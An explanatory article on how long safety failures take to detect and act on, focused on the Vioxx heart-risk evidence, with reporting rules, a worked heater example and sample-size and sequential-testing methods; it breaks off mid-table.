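# Detection lags in safety failures caught late: Vioxx, Takata, the 737 MAX, JPMorgan's risk model and learned systems

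## What is a detection lag, and how is it measured?

A detection lag is the time from the first failure that a fault causes to the day when the maker or the regulator recognises the cause. It can last for years, and people go on using the product throughout. Regulators need post-market surveillance, which means watching a product for harm after it has been approved or customers have begun to use it, because tests before sale involve few people for a short time. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that about 4% of new drugs are eventually withdrawn because of serious side effects that the trials before approval missed.

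Five failures have a public record detailed enough to measure their detection lags. Vioxx, a brand of the painkiller rofecoxib sold by the drug company Merck, raised patients' risk of heart attack. Metal-on-metal hips, artificial joints in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket, shed debris that damaged the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed a second operation. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators with a latent defect, a fault that is harmless at first and becomes dangerous with age or exposure. The propellant decayed in heat and humidity until some inflators burst and threw metal at the people in the car. On Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two aircraft crashed. At the bank JPMorgan, a new model understated the value at risk (VaR) of a portfolio that lost about $6 billion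 in 2012. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on a stated share of days, such as 95%.

Similar delays can arise with a learned system, which is software that engineers fit to data instead of programming with explicit rules. Drift is a change in such a system's performance caused by changes in its inputs, users or setting. Label delay is the wait between an output and the outcome that shows whether the output was right. It is a day for a forecast of tomorrow's trading loss, and perhaps years for a prediction that a patient will stay free of cancer.

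### Who must report what to whom

Each US industry has its own reporting duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires a drug's maker to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any serious adverse event that is not on the label within 15 calendar days of learning of it. The maker reports other adverse events quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly. An event in a study that the maker runs after approval needs a 15-day report only if the maker concludes that the drug may reasonably have caused it.

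The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* give medical device makers 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, and five working days when the hazard requires prompt remedial action. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker. They report serious injuries only to the maker, if they know who it is, and are not required to report malfunctions.

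The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires a carmaker or parts supplier to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations* also require the maker to send the agency copies of its notices to dealers and owners every month, and data every quarter.

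Aircraft makers must report certain listed failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010) gives fires and flight-control malfunctions as examples. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), exempts failures that the maker attributes to improper maintenance or use. Airlines report separately, within 96 hours, according to *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, a notice from ARSA, a trade association of repair stations.

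Banks have duties concerning their risk models even when the models have done no harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Weighted Assets* requires a national bank to get written approval from its federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, before it uses an internal model to calculate the capital it must hold against trading losses. The bank must promptly report material changes to the model and must backtest it by comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. This wording dates from October 2013, so it did not bind JPMorgan in 2012. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends similar comparisons for a wider range of bank models, but it sets no enforceable standard and excludes generative and agentic AI.

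The deadlines are short, but they limit only part of the delay. The drug deadline runs from receipt of a report, and the device deadline from awareness of an event. The car and aircraft deadlines run from the maker's own determination, and the car rule as written sets no time limit for reaching one. A company that debates for three years whether a defect affects safety, then reports it on the fourth working day after deciding that it does, appears to have met the five-day deadline.

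Reporting is also unreliable. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions. Even a complete set of reports lacks a denominator, the total amount of use (patients, flights, vehicle-years or predictions) needed to calculate a failure rate. A registry supplies one because it records every use of a type of product and follows each to a defined outcome.

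### The stages of delay

Published accounts often give a single figure for how long a failure took to become known. Breaking that figure down requires four intervals and a date.

- Latency is the time from first use of the product to the first failure that the fault causes.
- The detection lag runs from that first failure to recognition of the cause by the maker or regulator.
- The reporting lag runs from the maker's knowledge of a problem to the day it tells the regulator.
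- The action lag runs from recognition of the cause to a recall, withdrawal, grounding or rollback (a return to an earlier version).
- The evidence-sufficient date is the earliest date on which data then in existence would have passed a stated statistical test for harm.

In a hypothetical case, a firm sells a portable heater with a rubber seal that dries out over a couple of years, after which the heater can catch fire.

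| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2010 | The first customer switches on a heater | Latency starts |
| 1 September 2012 | A dried seal causes its first house fire | Latency ends (30 months); detection lag starts |
| 31 December 2013 | Fire-brigade records reach 30 heater fires | Evidence-sufficient date |
| 1 March 2014 | A company engineer reports cracked seals in returned heaters | Reporting lag starts |
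| 1 September 2014 | The company tells the regulator | Reporting lag ends (6 months) |
| 1 March 2015 | The regulator's laboratory shows that dried seals start fires | Detection lag ends (30 months); action lag starts |
| 1 September 2015 | The company recalls the heater | Action lag ends (6 months) |

The third row depends on the background rate, which is the rate at which the same harm occurs without the product (here, without its fault). Heaters with sound seals also start fires, say 1.5 a year for every 10,000 in use. By the end of 2013 customers have accumulated 100,000 heater-years, so about 15 fires would have happened anyway. The records show 30, so the relative risk, the rate of harm among users divided by the rate in a comparison group, is 2.

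Suppose the stated test is that chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in a thousand tries. If fires occur independently, the probability of 30 or more when 15 are expected is about 0.0004, which meets the test. Three months earlier, there had been 24 fires with 13 expected, a probability of about 0.004, which does not meet it. A less strict test would have given an earlier detection date from the same fires.

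Latency, detection lag and action lag add up to the 66 months from launch to recall. The reporting lag overlaps with the detection lag in this example, so adding it would count six months twice. For the first 16 months of the detection lag, before the evidence-sufficient date, no analysis of the fire records would have passed the test, and only more data or a different kind of data could have helped. An analysis would have passed in the remaining 14 months, but somebody had to examine the records. The company already had its engineer's report for the last year of that period.

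### Why published lags for the same failure differ

Analysts measure the lag from different starting points. For the heater, the time to recall is 66 months from first use, 36 from the first failure, 20 from the first significant result and 18 from the first internal document. All four figures are correct. The lag from first use shows how long customers were exposed, and the lag from the first failure shows how well surveillance worked. A court examining the company's conduct would probably use the lag from the first internal document.

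The length of a lag also depends on which event the analyst counts as its end. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that a trial with an excess of heart attacks reached the FDA in June 2000. Vioxx was withdrawn a little over four years after that, and more than five years after its launch. If the analyst counts the label warning of April 2002 as the end instead, the lag from June 2000 is 22 months.

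### Two ways to date the evidence

One way to measure a detection lag is to re-analyse the data in the order they became available. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, did this for Vioxx with a cumulative meta-analysis. They collected 18 randomised trials, assigned each trial's heart data to the year they first appeared in a submission to the FDA, a conference talk or a journal, and recalculated the pooled relative risk after adding each year's data. By the end of 2000, the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.22 to 4.33. Because the whole interval is above 1, the result passes the conventional test for harm.

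The date depends on the choice of harm. The same trials showed no excess of strokes (relative risk 1.02), so an analyst who had picked strokes would have found no evidence-sufficient date. The date also depends on whose data count. A file at the FDA is available to the regulator and the manufacturer but not to the prescribing doctor.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied the same idea to British general practitioners' records, cutting the data off at one, two, three, four and five years after the UK launch. In a nested case–control study, they compared patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with other Vioxx users of the same age, sex and medical practice, to see whether the patients who fell ill were more often taking the drug at the time. In a case-crossover study, they used only the patients who fell ill, and compared each one's prescriptions in the three months before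 the event with those in earlier three-month windows. The case-crossover analysis gave a significant result after two years and the case–control analysis after three.

In the case–control analysis, the estimated ratio was 1.48 at two years (interval 0.95 to 2.32) and 1.46 at three (1.18 to 1.81). The apparent harm had not grown, but the interval was narrower because there were more events. An evidence-sufficient date therefore depends partly on statistical power, which increases as data accumulate.

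The earlier date may also be unreliable. This kind of case-crossover study looks only backwards from the event, and use of a new drug tends to grow. A patient is therefore more likely to hold a prescription in a late window than in an early one even if the drug is harmless, which raises the ratio. The case-crossover ratio was 3.94 at two years and 1.83 over the whole period. That decline fits this explanation, though small early numbers could also have produced it.

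So re-analysis can show that the data that existed on a given day would have passed a given test, but not that anyone had brought those data together or thought to run the test.

To do that, investigators gather dated memos, emails, test results and complaints, work out who received each one and when, and look for the earliest that describes the problem. Reporting rules require companies to record some of these dates. A drug maker's report on an individual patient must give the date of the adverse event, the date the company heard of it and the date the company told the FDA, so anyone with the file can calculate the reporting lag for that patient. A carmaker's defect report must include a chronology of the events that led the company to determine there was a defect, with the dates it received warranty claims and field reports.

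Documents can prove that an office had a specific fact on a specific day. They are weaker evidence of how readers interpreted it, and they cannot by themselves show that the fact was enough to establish harm. The record is also incomplete, because it contains only what the company kept and what a court or investigator obtained.

The two methods are most useful together. If the data would have passed the statistical test years before anyone mentioned the problem in an internal document, probably nobody was looking for it. If someone raised the concern in a memo first, they suspected a problem that the data could not yet confirm. If both dates fall well before the recall, ignorance does not explain the delay.

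### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. It most obviously affects reconstructions from documents. An investigator who knows that a seal failed will find the engineer's note about seals, but may never open the notes that express just as much worry about the switch and the cable.

Re-analysis is partly protected from hindsight because the arithmetic comes out the same whoever does it, but hindsight can still influence which question is asked. Jüni and colleagues, whose paper appeared online about five weeks after Vioxx was withdrawn, knew to count heart attacks. A monitoring team in 2000 would have been watching for many possible harms at once, and would have needed a stricter test to avoid frequent false alarms.

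One check is to ask what informed people thought just before the outcome. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2004) reported that Merck consulted a group of advisers in September 2004, the month it withdrew Vioxx, and that many of them recommended keeping the drug on sale. This is some evidence that withdrawal was not the obvious course, but it is limited. The advisers were Merck's own, and their reported reason, that patients need a choice of drugs, is a judgement about benefits that does not dispute the heart risk.

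Better dating would not correct the bias in how these cases were selected. Vioxx, Takata and the rest became famous partly because the response came late. A fault that a maker catches in its third week seldom gets an inquiry or a book, and neither does a suspicious cluster of reports that later fades to nothing. The average of the five lags is therefore a poor guide to how long detection usually takes. Selection also makes it hard to identify what caused the delays. If all five makers had a plausible innocent explanation for the early failures, that may be why they were slow, or makers may nearly always have such an explanation, including those who acted within a month. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a comparison with faults caught quickly, or with large samples of recalls and withdrawals that were not chosen for their delay.

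## How long did Vioxx stay on sale after its heart risk could be seen?

The FDA approved Vioxx on 21 May 1999, and Merck withdrew it 64 months later, on 30 September 2004. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that more than 80 million patients had taken it by then. Published estimates of how long Vioxx stayed on sale after the data were good enough to show that it causes heart attacks range from one week to about four years.

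The delay is hard to measure partly because nobody can identify the first heart attack Vioxx caused. An airbag inflator that bursts leaves metal in the car, but a heart attack in a Vioxx user looks like any other heart attack. The harm is visible only as more heart attacks among users than in a comparison group, and most of the argument about Vioxx is over which comparison group to trust.

### How blocking COX-2 could promote clotting

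Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen, known as non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), block both forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase (COX). COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, while COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue. Vioxx blocks COX-2 but not COX-1, so Merck expected it to relieve pain with fewer ulcers.

Both forms also affect clotting. Platelets, the blood cells that clump together to form clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which narrows blood vessels and encourages clumping. Prostacyclin has the opposite effects. Volunteers in early studies excreted less of a prostacyclin breakdown product when they took Vioxx, which indicated that COX-2 makes much of the body's prostacyclin. A drug that lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane could therefore make clots more likely.

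Merck had this result several months before it finished the last trials for approval, and it included the data in its 1998 application, according to its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which it wrote for the FDA's advisers after the withdrawal. So the FDA had a reason to suspect the drug before it went on sale. But the application also covered eight trials with about 5,400 patients, in which serious clotting events were about as common with Vioxx as with other NSAIDs (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.50 to 1.67). This is weak reassurance because the interval includes a two-thirds increase in risk. Merck took the theory seriously enough to set up panels of outside specialists in late 1998 to judge each suspected clotting event in later trials without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

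### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

The first of those trials was VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), which Merck ran from January 1999 to March 2000 to prove that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. For a median of nine months, half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day.

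The trial had no placebo group. Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee that patients on placebo would have had no pain relief and would have left the study. Merck also excluded people taking low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, because aspirin itself causes stomach bleeding. Both decisions were sensible for a study of stomach side effects, but they made the heart results harder to interpret.

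Vioxx patients had 54% fewer ulcers, perforations and bleeds than naproxen patients. But 45 of them had a confirmed clotting event, against 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00). The clotting rates began to diverge after about a month. Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference. They were five times as common with Vioxx in the FDA's files, but four times as common in the journal article on the trial.

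Because VIGOR compared Vioxx only with naproxen, the ratio of heart attacks between the two groups could not show whether Vioxx had caused them or naproxen had prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen had been protective, and the laboratory evidence for this was respectable. At the dose used in VIGOR, naproxen suppressed platelet clumping almost completely from one dose to the next, as aspirin does. Ibuprofen did so only at its peak, and diclofenac, another NSAID, suppressed clumping by less than 40%. Flurbiprofen, an NSAID that also acts strongly on platelets, had cut heart attacks by 71% in a placebo-controlled trial of 464 patients who had just had one.

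Merck was also running two placebo-controlled trials in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. By September 2000, patients on Vioxx had slightly fewer clotting events than those on placebo (ratio 0.85, interval 0.53 to 1.35). This was probably the company's best evidence, because the interval excludes a harm as large as the difference in VIGOR. But the Alzheimer's patients took half the dose used in VIGOR.

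The naproxen explanation was weak because it required such a large protective effect. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 58% of clotting events to produce a ratio of 2.38, and 80% of heart attacks to produce a ratio of five. No large placebo-controlled trial had tested whether naproxen prevented either. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that there had been "very little evidence" for the idea.

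An FDA advisory committee discussed VIGOR in February 2001 and, by Woodcock's account, concluded that nobody knew the cause. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about promotion that, as CBS News quotes it, "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings". The label changed on 11 April 2002. It now reported that Vioxx patients had more heart attacks than naproxen patients, and it advised caution in patients with ischaemic heart disease (narrowed coronary arteries). It also included the reassuring Alzheimer's data, which showed about as many clotting events on Vioxx as on placebo. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002) reported that Merck emphasised the placebo comparisons at a press conference the day after the label changed.

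### APPROVe and the withdrawal

A placebo-controlled trial designed to count heart attacks could have settled the matter. Merck considered running one in patients with acute coronary syndrome (a recent heart attack or unstable angina) but rejected the idea. Instead, in October 2002, it finalised a plan to pool heart data from three placebo-controlled trials with other purposes, which together would have more than 25,000 patients. The board meant to oversee heart safety across the three trials never met. Only APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) had begun before 2002. It had been enrolling patients since February 2000 to test whether taking 25 mg of Vioxx a day for three years would stop bowel polyps from coming back.

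On 23 September 2004, the monitoring board for APPROVe, a trial with 2,586 patients, told Merck that patients on Vioxx were having heart attacks and strokes at about twice the rate of those on placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had a thrombotic (clotting) event, against 26 on placebo. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September, met its officials on 28 September and withdrew the drug on 30 September. Kweder called the result "the first demonstration of a difference in comparison to a placebo group".

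FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* explains that the board had not stopped the trial sooner because there was no increase in confirmed events during the first 18 months. Merck had seen something similar a year earlier, in the final Alzheimer's data of 2003. The overall relative risk was 1.01 (0.67 to 1.53), but Vioxx patients had fewer events than placebo patients in the first 18 months and more afterwards. Merck looked for the same pattern in its other trials, did not find it, and attributed the result to chance.

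The 18-month threshold may be an artefact of small numbers. Researchers who followed the APPROVe patients for a further year described the data as "compatible with an early increase in risk", according to Health Imaging's *Lancet: Vioxx substantially increases risk of stroke, MI and death*. The divergence after one month in VIGOR also suggests an early effect, at least at the higher dose.

### Was the evidence sufficient by the end of 2000?

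Jüni and colleagues concluded from their cumulative meta-analysis that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. The relative risk of 2.30 that they found for the end of 2000 came from Merck's own trials, which compared Vioxx with placebo, with naproxen and with other NSAIDs. Much of the evidence came from VIGOR. Before adding it, they had 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients and a P value of 0.855, which means that chance alone would usually produce a difference at least that large. Adding VIGOR raised the total to 40 heart attacks and lowered the P value to 0.070. The next trial added four more heart attacks and lowered the P value to 0.034, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. By the end of 2001 the total was 64, including 52 in patients taking Vioxx.

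Because VIGOR counted for so much, the possibility that naproxen had protected patients' hearts had to be tested. A pooled analysis of 11 observational studies, which compared heart attack rates in people who did and did not take naproxen, gave a relative risk of 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99). A reduction of 14% would make a harmless drug look only 1.16 times as risky as naproxen. The studies that Merck had funded showed larger protective effects than the others. The 0.86 figure could understate naproxen's protection in a supervised trial, because naproxen has to be taken strictly twice a day to work like aspirin and patients in ordinary life skip doses, but the understatement would have to be enormous to explain VIGOR's result.

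The other half of their answer is less convincing. They reported little evidence that the relative risk depended on the comparison drug, with a P value of 0.41 for the difference. But the estimates themselves vary a good deal:

| Comparison group | Relative risk of heart attack with Vioxx | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
| NSAIDs other than naproxen | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
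| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |

This is roughly the pattern Merck's explanation predicts. The test for a difference had little chance of detecting it, because there were so few heart attacks outside the naproxen trials. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the groups as independent, puts the naproxen ratio at 2.8 times the placebo ratio, with an interval from 0.7 to 11. The true ratios would have to differ about sevenfold for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without the naproxen comparisons, the other two groups give a combined ratio of about 1.29 (0.60 to 2.74), which is not statistically significant.

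So the case that the risk could be seen by the end of 2000 depends on the naproxen trials, corrected for naproxen's own effect on heart risk. The corrected result still supports Jüni and colleagues. Multiplying the trials' relative risk of 2.93 by 0.86, the estimated effect of naproxen, gives 2.52, with an interval from 1.17 to 5.44. Even with the most protective value in their range, 0.75, the lower limit stays just above 1.

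Only one of the 11 naproxen studies had appeared by the end of 2000. Six more came out in 2002, and three of those seemed at the time to support Merck. An analyst working in December 2000 could have shown that Vioxx patients had more heart attacks than naproxen patients, and could have said that a 60% or 80% protective effect from naproxen was hard to believe, but did not yet have the number needed to make that argument quantitative. Jüni and colleagues applied their cumulative method to the Vioxx trials but not to the naproxen studies. If they had applied it to both, the date at which they judged the evidence sufficient would probably have been 2002 or later.

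Merck's reply was more sweeping. Andreas Moan of its Norwegian subsidiary wrote in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association that the meta-analysis had merged data that cannot be combined statistically, so its result was wrong. Moan (2005), *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?"), also quotes the Swedish drug regulator's conclusion that before APPROVe no controlled data suggested that Vioxx differed from placebo in heart attack risk. The regulator's view carries more weight than Merck's own, and *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, also concluded that conclusive evidence from adequately powered trials had been lacking.

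Merck had pooled its trials repeatedly from 2000 to 2003, always keeping comparisons with naproxen separate, and had found no discernible difference between Vioxx and placebo in a combined count of heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths. Jüni and colleagues objected that such a count hides an effect confined to heart attacks. Their data partly support this, since the relative risk fell from 2.24 to 1.55 when they used a similar combined outcome.

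### The placebo trials on their own

In 2009, Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen question by comparing Vioxx only with placebo. They used individual patient data from 30 Merck trials with 20,152 people and repeated the analysis, adding trials in the order they finished. They counted clotting events reported by the trial doctors, plus deaths from any cause.

| Data up to | Rate ratio, Vioxx against placebo | 95% interval | P value |
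|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | .07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | .05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | .02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | below .001 |

If this is right, the Swedish regulator was wrong about the controlled data, or had not seen all of it. The ratio for December 2000 is based on few events, as its fall to 1.35 six months later suggests. From June 2001 the estimate barely changes and its interval narrows, as expected if the effect is real and moderate in size.

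Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* discloses that all six authors had worked as paid consultants for plaintiffs suing Merck and obtained the data through that litigation. That does not change the arithmetic, but it is a reason to examine the choice of outcome closely. Counting deaths from any cause brings in the Alzheimer's trials, where more patients died on Vioxx than on placebo and Merck saw no pattern in the causes. Merck's count, restricted to clotting events, gave 1.01 in the same trials. Someone choosing the outcome in 2000, before seeing any results, might reasonably have chosen either. A P value of exactly .05 is also weaker evidence when the analyst tests again after each trial, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

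The April 2002 result is more reliable, and it falls in the same month as the new label. Doctors were then reading that placebo-controlled trials showed no excess, but pooling all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials would have shown a 39% excess on this broader measure. Merck could have done that pooling, but outside doctors could not, because independent researchers got the data only through the lawsuits.

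### How many people the delay harmed

David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, led a 2005 study with Campen and other colleagues. They used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group, to follow patients in California aged 18 to 84 who took an NSAID between 1999 and 2001. They compared patients who developed serious coronary heart disease with similar patients who did not. The risk was 34% higher with Vioxx than with other NSAIDs, and there were an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of coronary heart disease since launch, according to the Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study*, a trade report on the paper. HealthDay's *Study blames Vioxx for up to 140,000 cases of heart disease* (2005) reported that up to 40% of those cases may have been fatal. Graham's study also found 14% more coronary disease with naproxen, which is further evidence against the theory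 that naproxen protects the heart.

No one counted the excess cases, so they have to be estimated by multiplying the amount of use by the background rate and by the proportional increase in risk. The last two are uncertain. US pharmacies filled about 105 million Vioxx prescriptions by August 2004. If each lasted a month, that is 8.75 million patient-years. Middle-aged and elderly patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme had 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. At that rate, about 100,000 users would have had a heart attack without the drug, and a 34% increase in risk adds about 35,000. Getting 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases requires a relative risk of 1.9 to 2.4, which is close to the ratios in APPROVe and VIGOR and well above the ratio in Kaiser's patients. With the background rate in Merck's trials, 1.45 per 1,000, even a doubling of risk would add only about 13,000.

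An early version of the study, which the FDA posted in November 2004, estimated that there were over 27,000 more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003 than if the same patients had taken celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug. Tens of thousands of excess cases seems a fair reading of these estimates. The upper figure depends on applying the trials' higher ratios to a population already at high risk.

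### The length of each stage

The time from evidence to withdrawal depends on which test one accepts.

| Test for harm | Date the data passed | Time to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR alone, clotting events against naproxen | March 2000 | 54 months |
| Jüni and colleagues, heart attacks against all comparison drugs | End of 2000 | 45 months |
| Ross and colleagues, clotting events and deaths against placebo, P = .05 | June 2001 | 39 months |
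| The same, P = .02 | April 2002 | 29 months |
| APPROVe alone, the position of Merck and the Swedish regulator | 23 September 2004 | 7 days |

April 2002 is the most defensible of these dates for anyone who wants proof from comparisons with placebo. It does not depend on naproxen's effects, and the result clears the usual threshold by some margin. However, identifying the risk by then requires access to all of Merck's data and an outcome measure that includes deaths from any cause.

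The latency and the detection lag depend on how quickly the drug does harm. If it can cause a heart attack within weeks, the first cases among customers came soon after the 1999 launch, and the detection lag was a little over five years. If Merck was right that the risk rises only after 18 months of use, the first case came no earlier than November 2000, and the lag was at most 46 months.

The reporting lag was short by comparison. Moan writes that Merck informed regulators in March 2000, the month VIGOR's first results arrived, and the company applied in June to add the results to the label. In 2004 it contacted the FDA four days after hearing from APPROVe's monitoring board. The action lag was seven days if recognition came with APPROVe, or more than 29 months if it came with the label change of April 2002. However, that label recorded a difference between two drugs without establishing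 which of them had caused it.

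## How much use does it take to see extra harm when the same harm is common?

No single doctor could have noticed that Vioxx was causing heart attacks. At the Tennessee Medicaid rate of 11.6 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, a doctor with 100 patients on a harmless painkiller would see about one a year. If those patients instead took a painkiller that raised the risk by 40%, the doctor would see one extra heart attack roughly every two years, often in a patient who also smoked or had high blood pressure.

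If a patient taking the drug has a heart attack, it is more likely to have another cause. With a relative risk of 1.4, users have 140 heart attacks for every 100 that would have happened anyway. The drug accounts for 40 of the 140, so the chance that it caused any particular one is roughly 29%. With a relative risk of 100, that chance would be 99%.

Reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, fit this account. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* counted 2,422 reports of acute heart attack with rofecoxib as a suspected cause, and 93% of those heart attacks happened before Merck withdrew the drug. Yet the first report arrived in the last quarter of 2003, and the total became statistically unusual only a year later, after the withdrawal. The true dates may be somewhat earlier, because the search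 included "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction".

### When a few cases are enough

Thalidomide, a sedative that some women took for morning sickness, left babies with shortened or missing limbs. Such defects were otherwise so rare that few obstetricians ever saw one. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, suspected the drug after delivering three affected babies whose mothers had taken it. Although the defects were so rare, the drug stayed on sale in West Germany for about four years, from October 1957 until its maker withdrew it in November 1961. The defects appeared months after the mothers took the pills, and most doctors saw one case or none.

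Regulators acted much faster on RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999 the US vaccine-reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one section of bowel slides inside the next. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine that month, less than 11 months after licensing, and the maker withdrew it in October.

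The number of reports was unremarkable. Before the vaccine, about 51 in every 100,000 US infants had an intussusception each year, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses. At that rate, about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose, and only 12 of the reported infants fell ill in that week, though the reporting system was known to miss many cases. The timing was more suspicious, because unrelated cases would not cluster in the days after vaccination. Later studies put the excess at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, which suggests about 100 extra cases in all. Vioxx patients took their pills for months, so their heart attacks showed no similar clustering.

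### How many patient-years a comparison needs

Without such a pattern, a safety team has to compare rates. Suppose it follows two groups, one on the drug and one not, for N patient-years each. If heart attacks occur at a rate of r1 per patient-year without the drug and r2 with it, the expected number of extra heart attacks in the drug group is N × (r2 − r1).

Chance also moves the counts. If heart attacks occur independently, the variance of each count equals its expected value, and the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of N × (r1 + r2). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least z_a = 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing (the test's power), the expected difference must be another z_b = 0.84 standard deviations higher. Setting N × (r2 − r1) equal to 2.80 standard deviations, squaring both sides and dividing by N gives:

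N = (z_a + z_b)² × (r1 + r2) / (r1 − r2)²

The first term is 7.85. The background rate in Merck's trials was 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, so r1 is 0.00145. If the risk doubles, r2 is 0.00290 and the team needs 7.85 × 0.00435 / 0.00145², or about 16,000 patient-years per group. If the risk rises by 40%, r2 is 0.00203 and the team needs about 81,000, which is five times as much use to detect an excess two-fifths as large.

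| Rate per 1,000 patient-years, without and with the drug | Relative risk | Patient-years needed per group | Expected cases, without and with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 and 2.90 | 2.0 | 16,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1.45 and 2.03 | 1.4 | 81,000 | 118 and 165 |
| 11.60 and 12.18 | 1.05 | 555,000 | 6,436 and 6,758 |
| 0 and 0.58 | no finite value | 13,500 | 0 and 8 |

The last three rows have the same excess, 0.58 cases per 1,000 patient-years. When the harm never occurs otherwise, eight cases are enough to detect the excess, though the formula is rough for such small counts and in practice people would become suspicious sooner. At the background rate in Tennessee, detecting it takes 41 times as much use.

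A high background rate makes detection easier, however, when the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, a study of the Tennessee patients would detect the harm after about 10,000 patient-years per group, because they would have eight times as many extra heart attacks as the trial patients. Trials that enrol healthy people therefore need far more patients to find this kind of harm. At the trial background rate, the increase had to be fourfold for VIGOR, with about 3,000 patient-years per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

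A small relative increase in risk can also mean many deaths. At the Tennessee background rate, a 5% increase would have meant about 5,000 extra heart attacks over the 8.75 million patient-years of US use. If a third were fatal, about 1,700 people would have died from an effect that a comparison of half a million patient-years per group could miss.

Vioxx was used widely enough for its harm to be discovered sooner. At the average rate of use over its time on the market, US patients accumulated 81,000 patient-years in under three weeks. But nobody was routinely linking their prescriptions to their hospital records and comparing them with other patients.

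### How to look repeatedly without raising false alarms

The formula assumes a single analysis, but a safety team would rather check every month and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. If the team applies an ordinary 5% test each time, a harmless drug will fail at least one of five evenly spaced tests about 14% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 25% of the time.

Sequential testing sets a stricter threshold that covers the whole series of looks. The original version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares the hypothesis of no harm with one particular increase in risk that the team picks beforehand. A later version, the maximised test or maxSPRT, uses whatever increase fits the data best. Where the background rate is well known, it works like this:

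1. Before surveillance starts, the team chooses the drug, the harm, the total chance of a false alarm (say 5%) and how long to continue.
2. At each look, it counts the cases among users so far, c, and calculates how many to expect at the background rate, m.
3. If c is larger than m, it calculates c × ln(c/m) − (c − m). This is the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the best-fitting increase than under no increase.
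4. If the result exceeds a critical value, the team declares a signal and investigates. Otherwise it waits for the next look.

The critical value is usually between 3 and 4, compared with 1.35 for a single one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose the critical value is 3.7 and users have heart attacks at 1.5 times the background rate of 1.45 per 1,000.

| Patient-years among users so far | Expected heart attacks | Observed | Test result |
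|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 8 | 12 | 0.87 |
| 13,800 | 20 | 30 | 2.16 |
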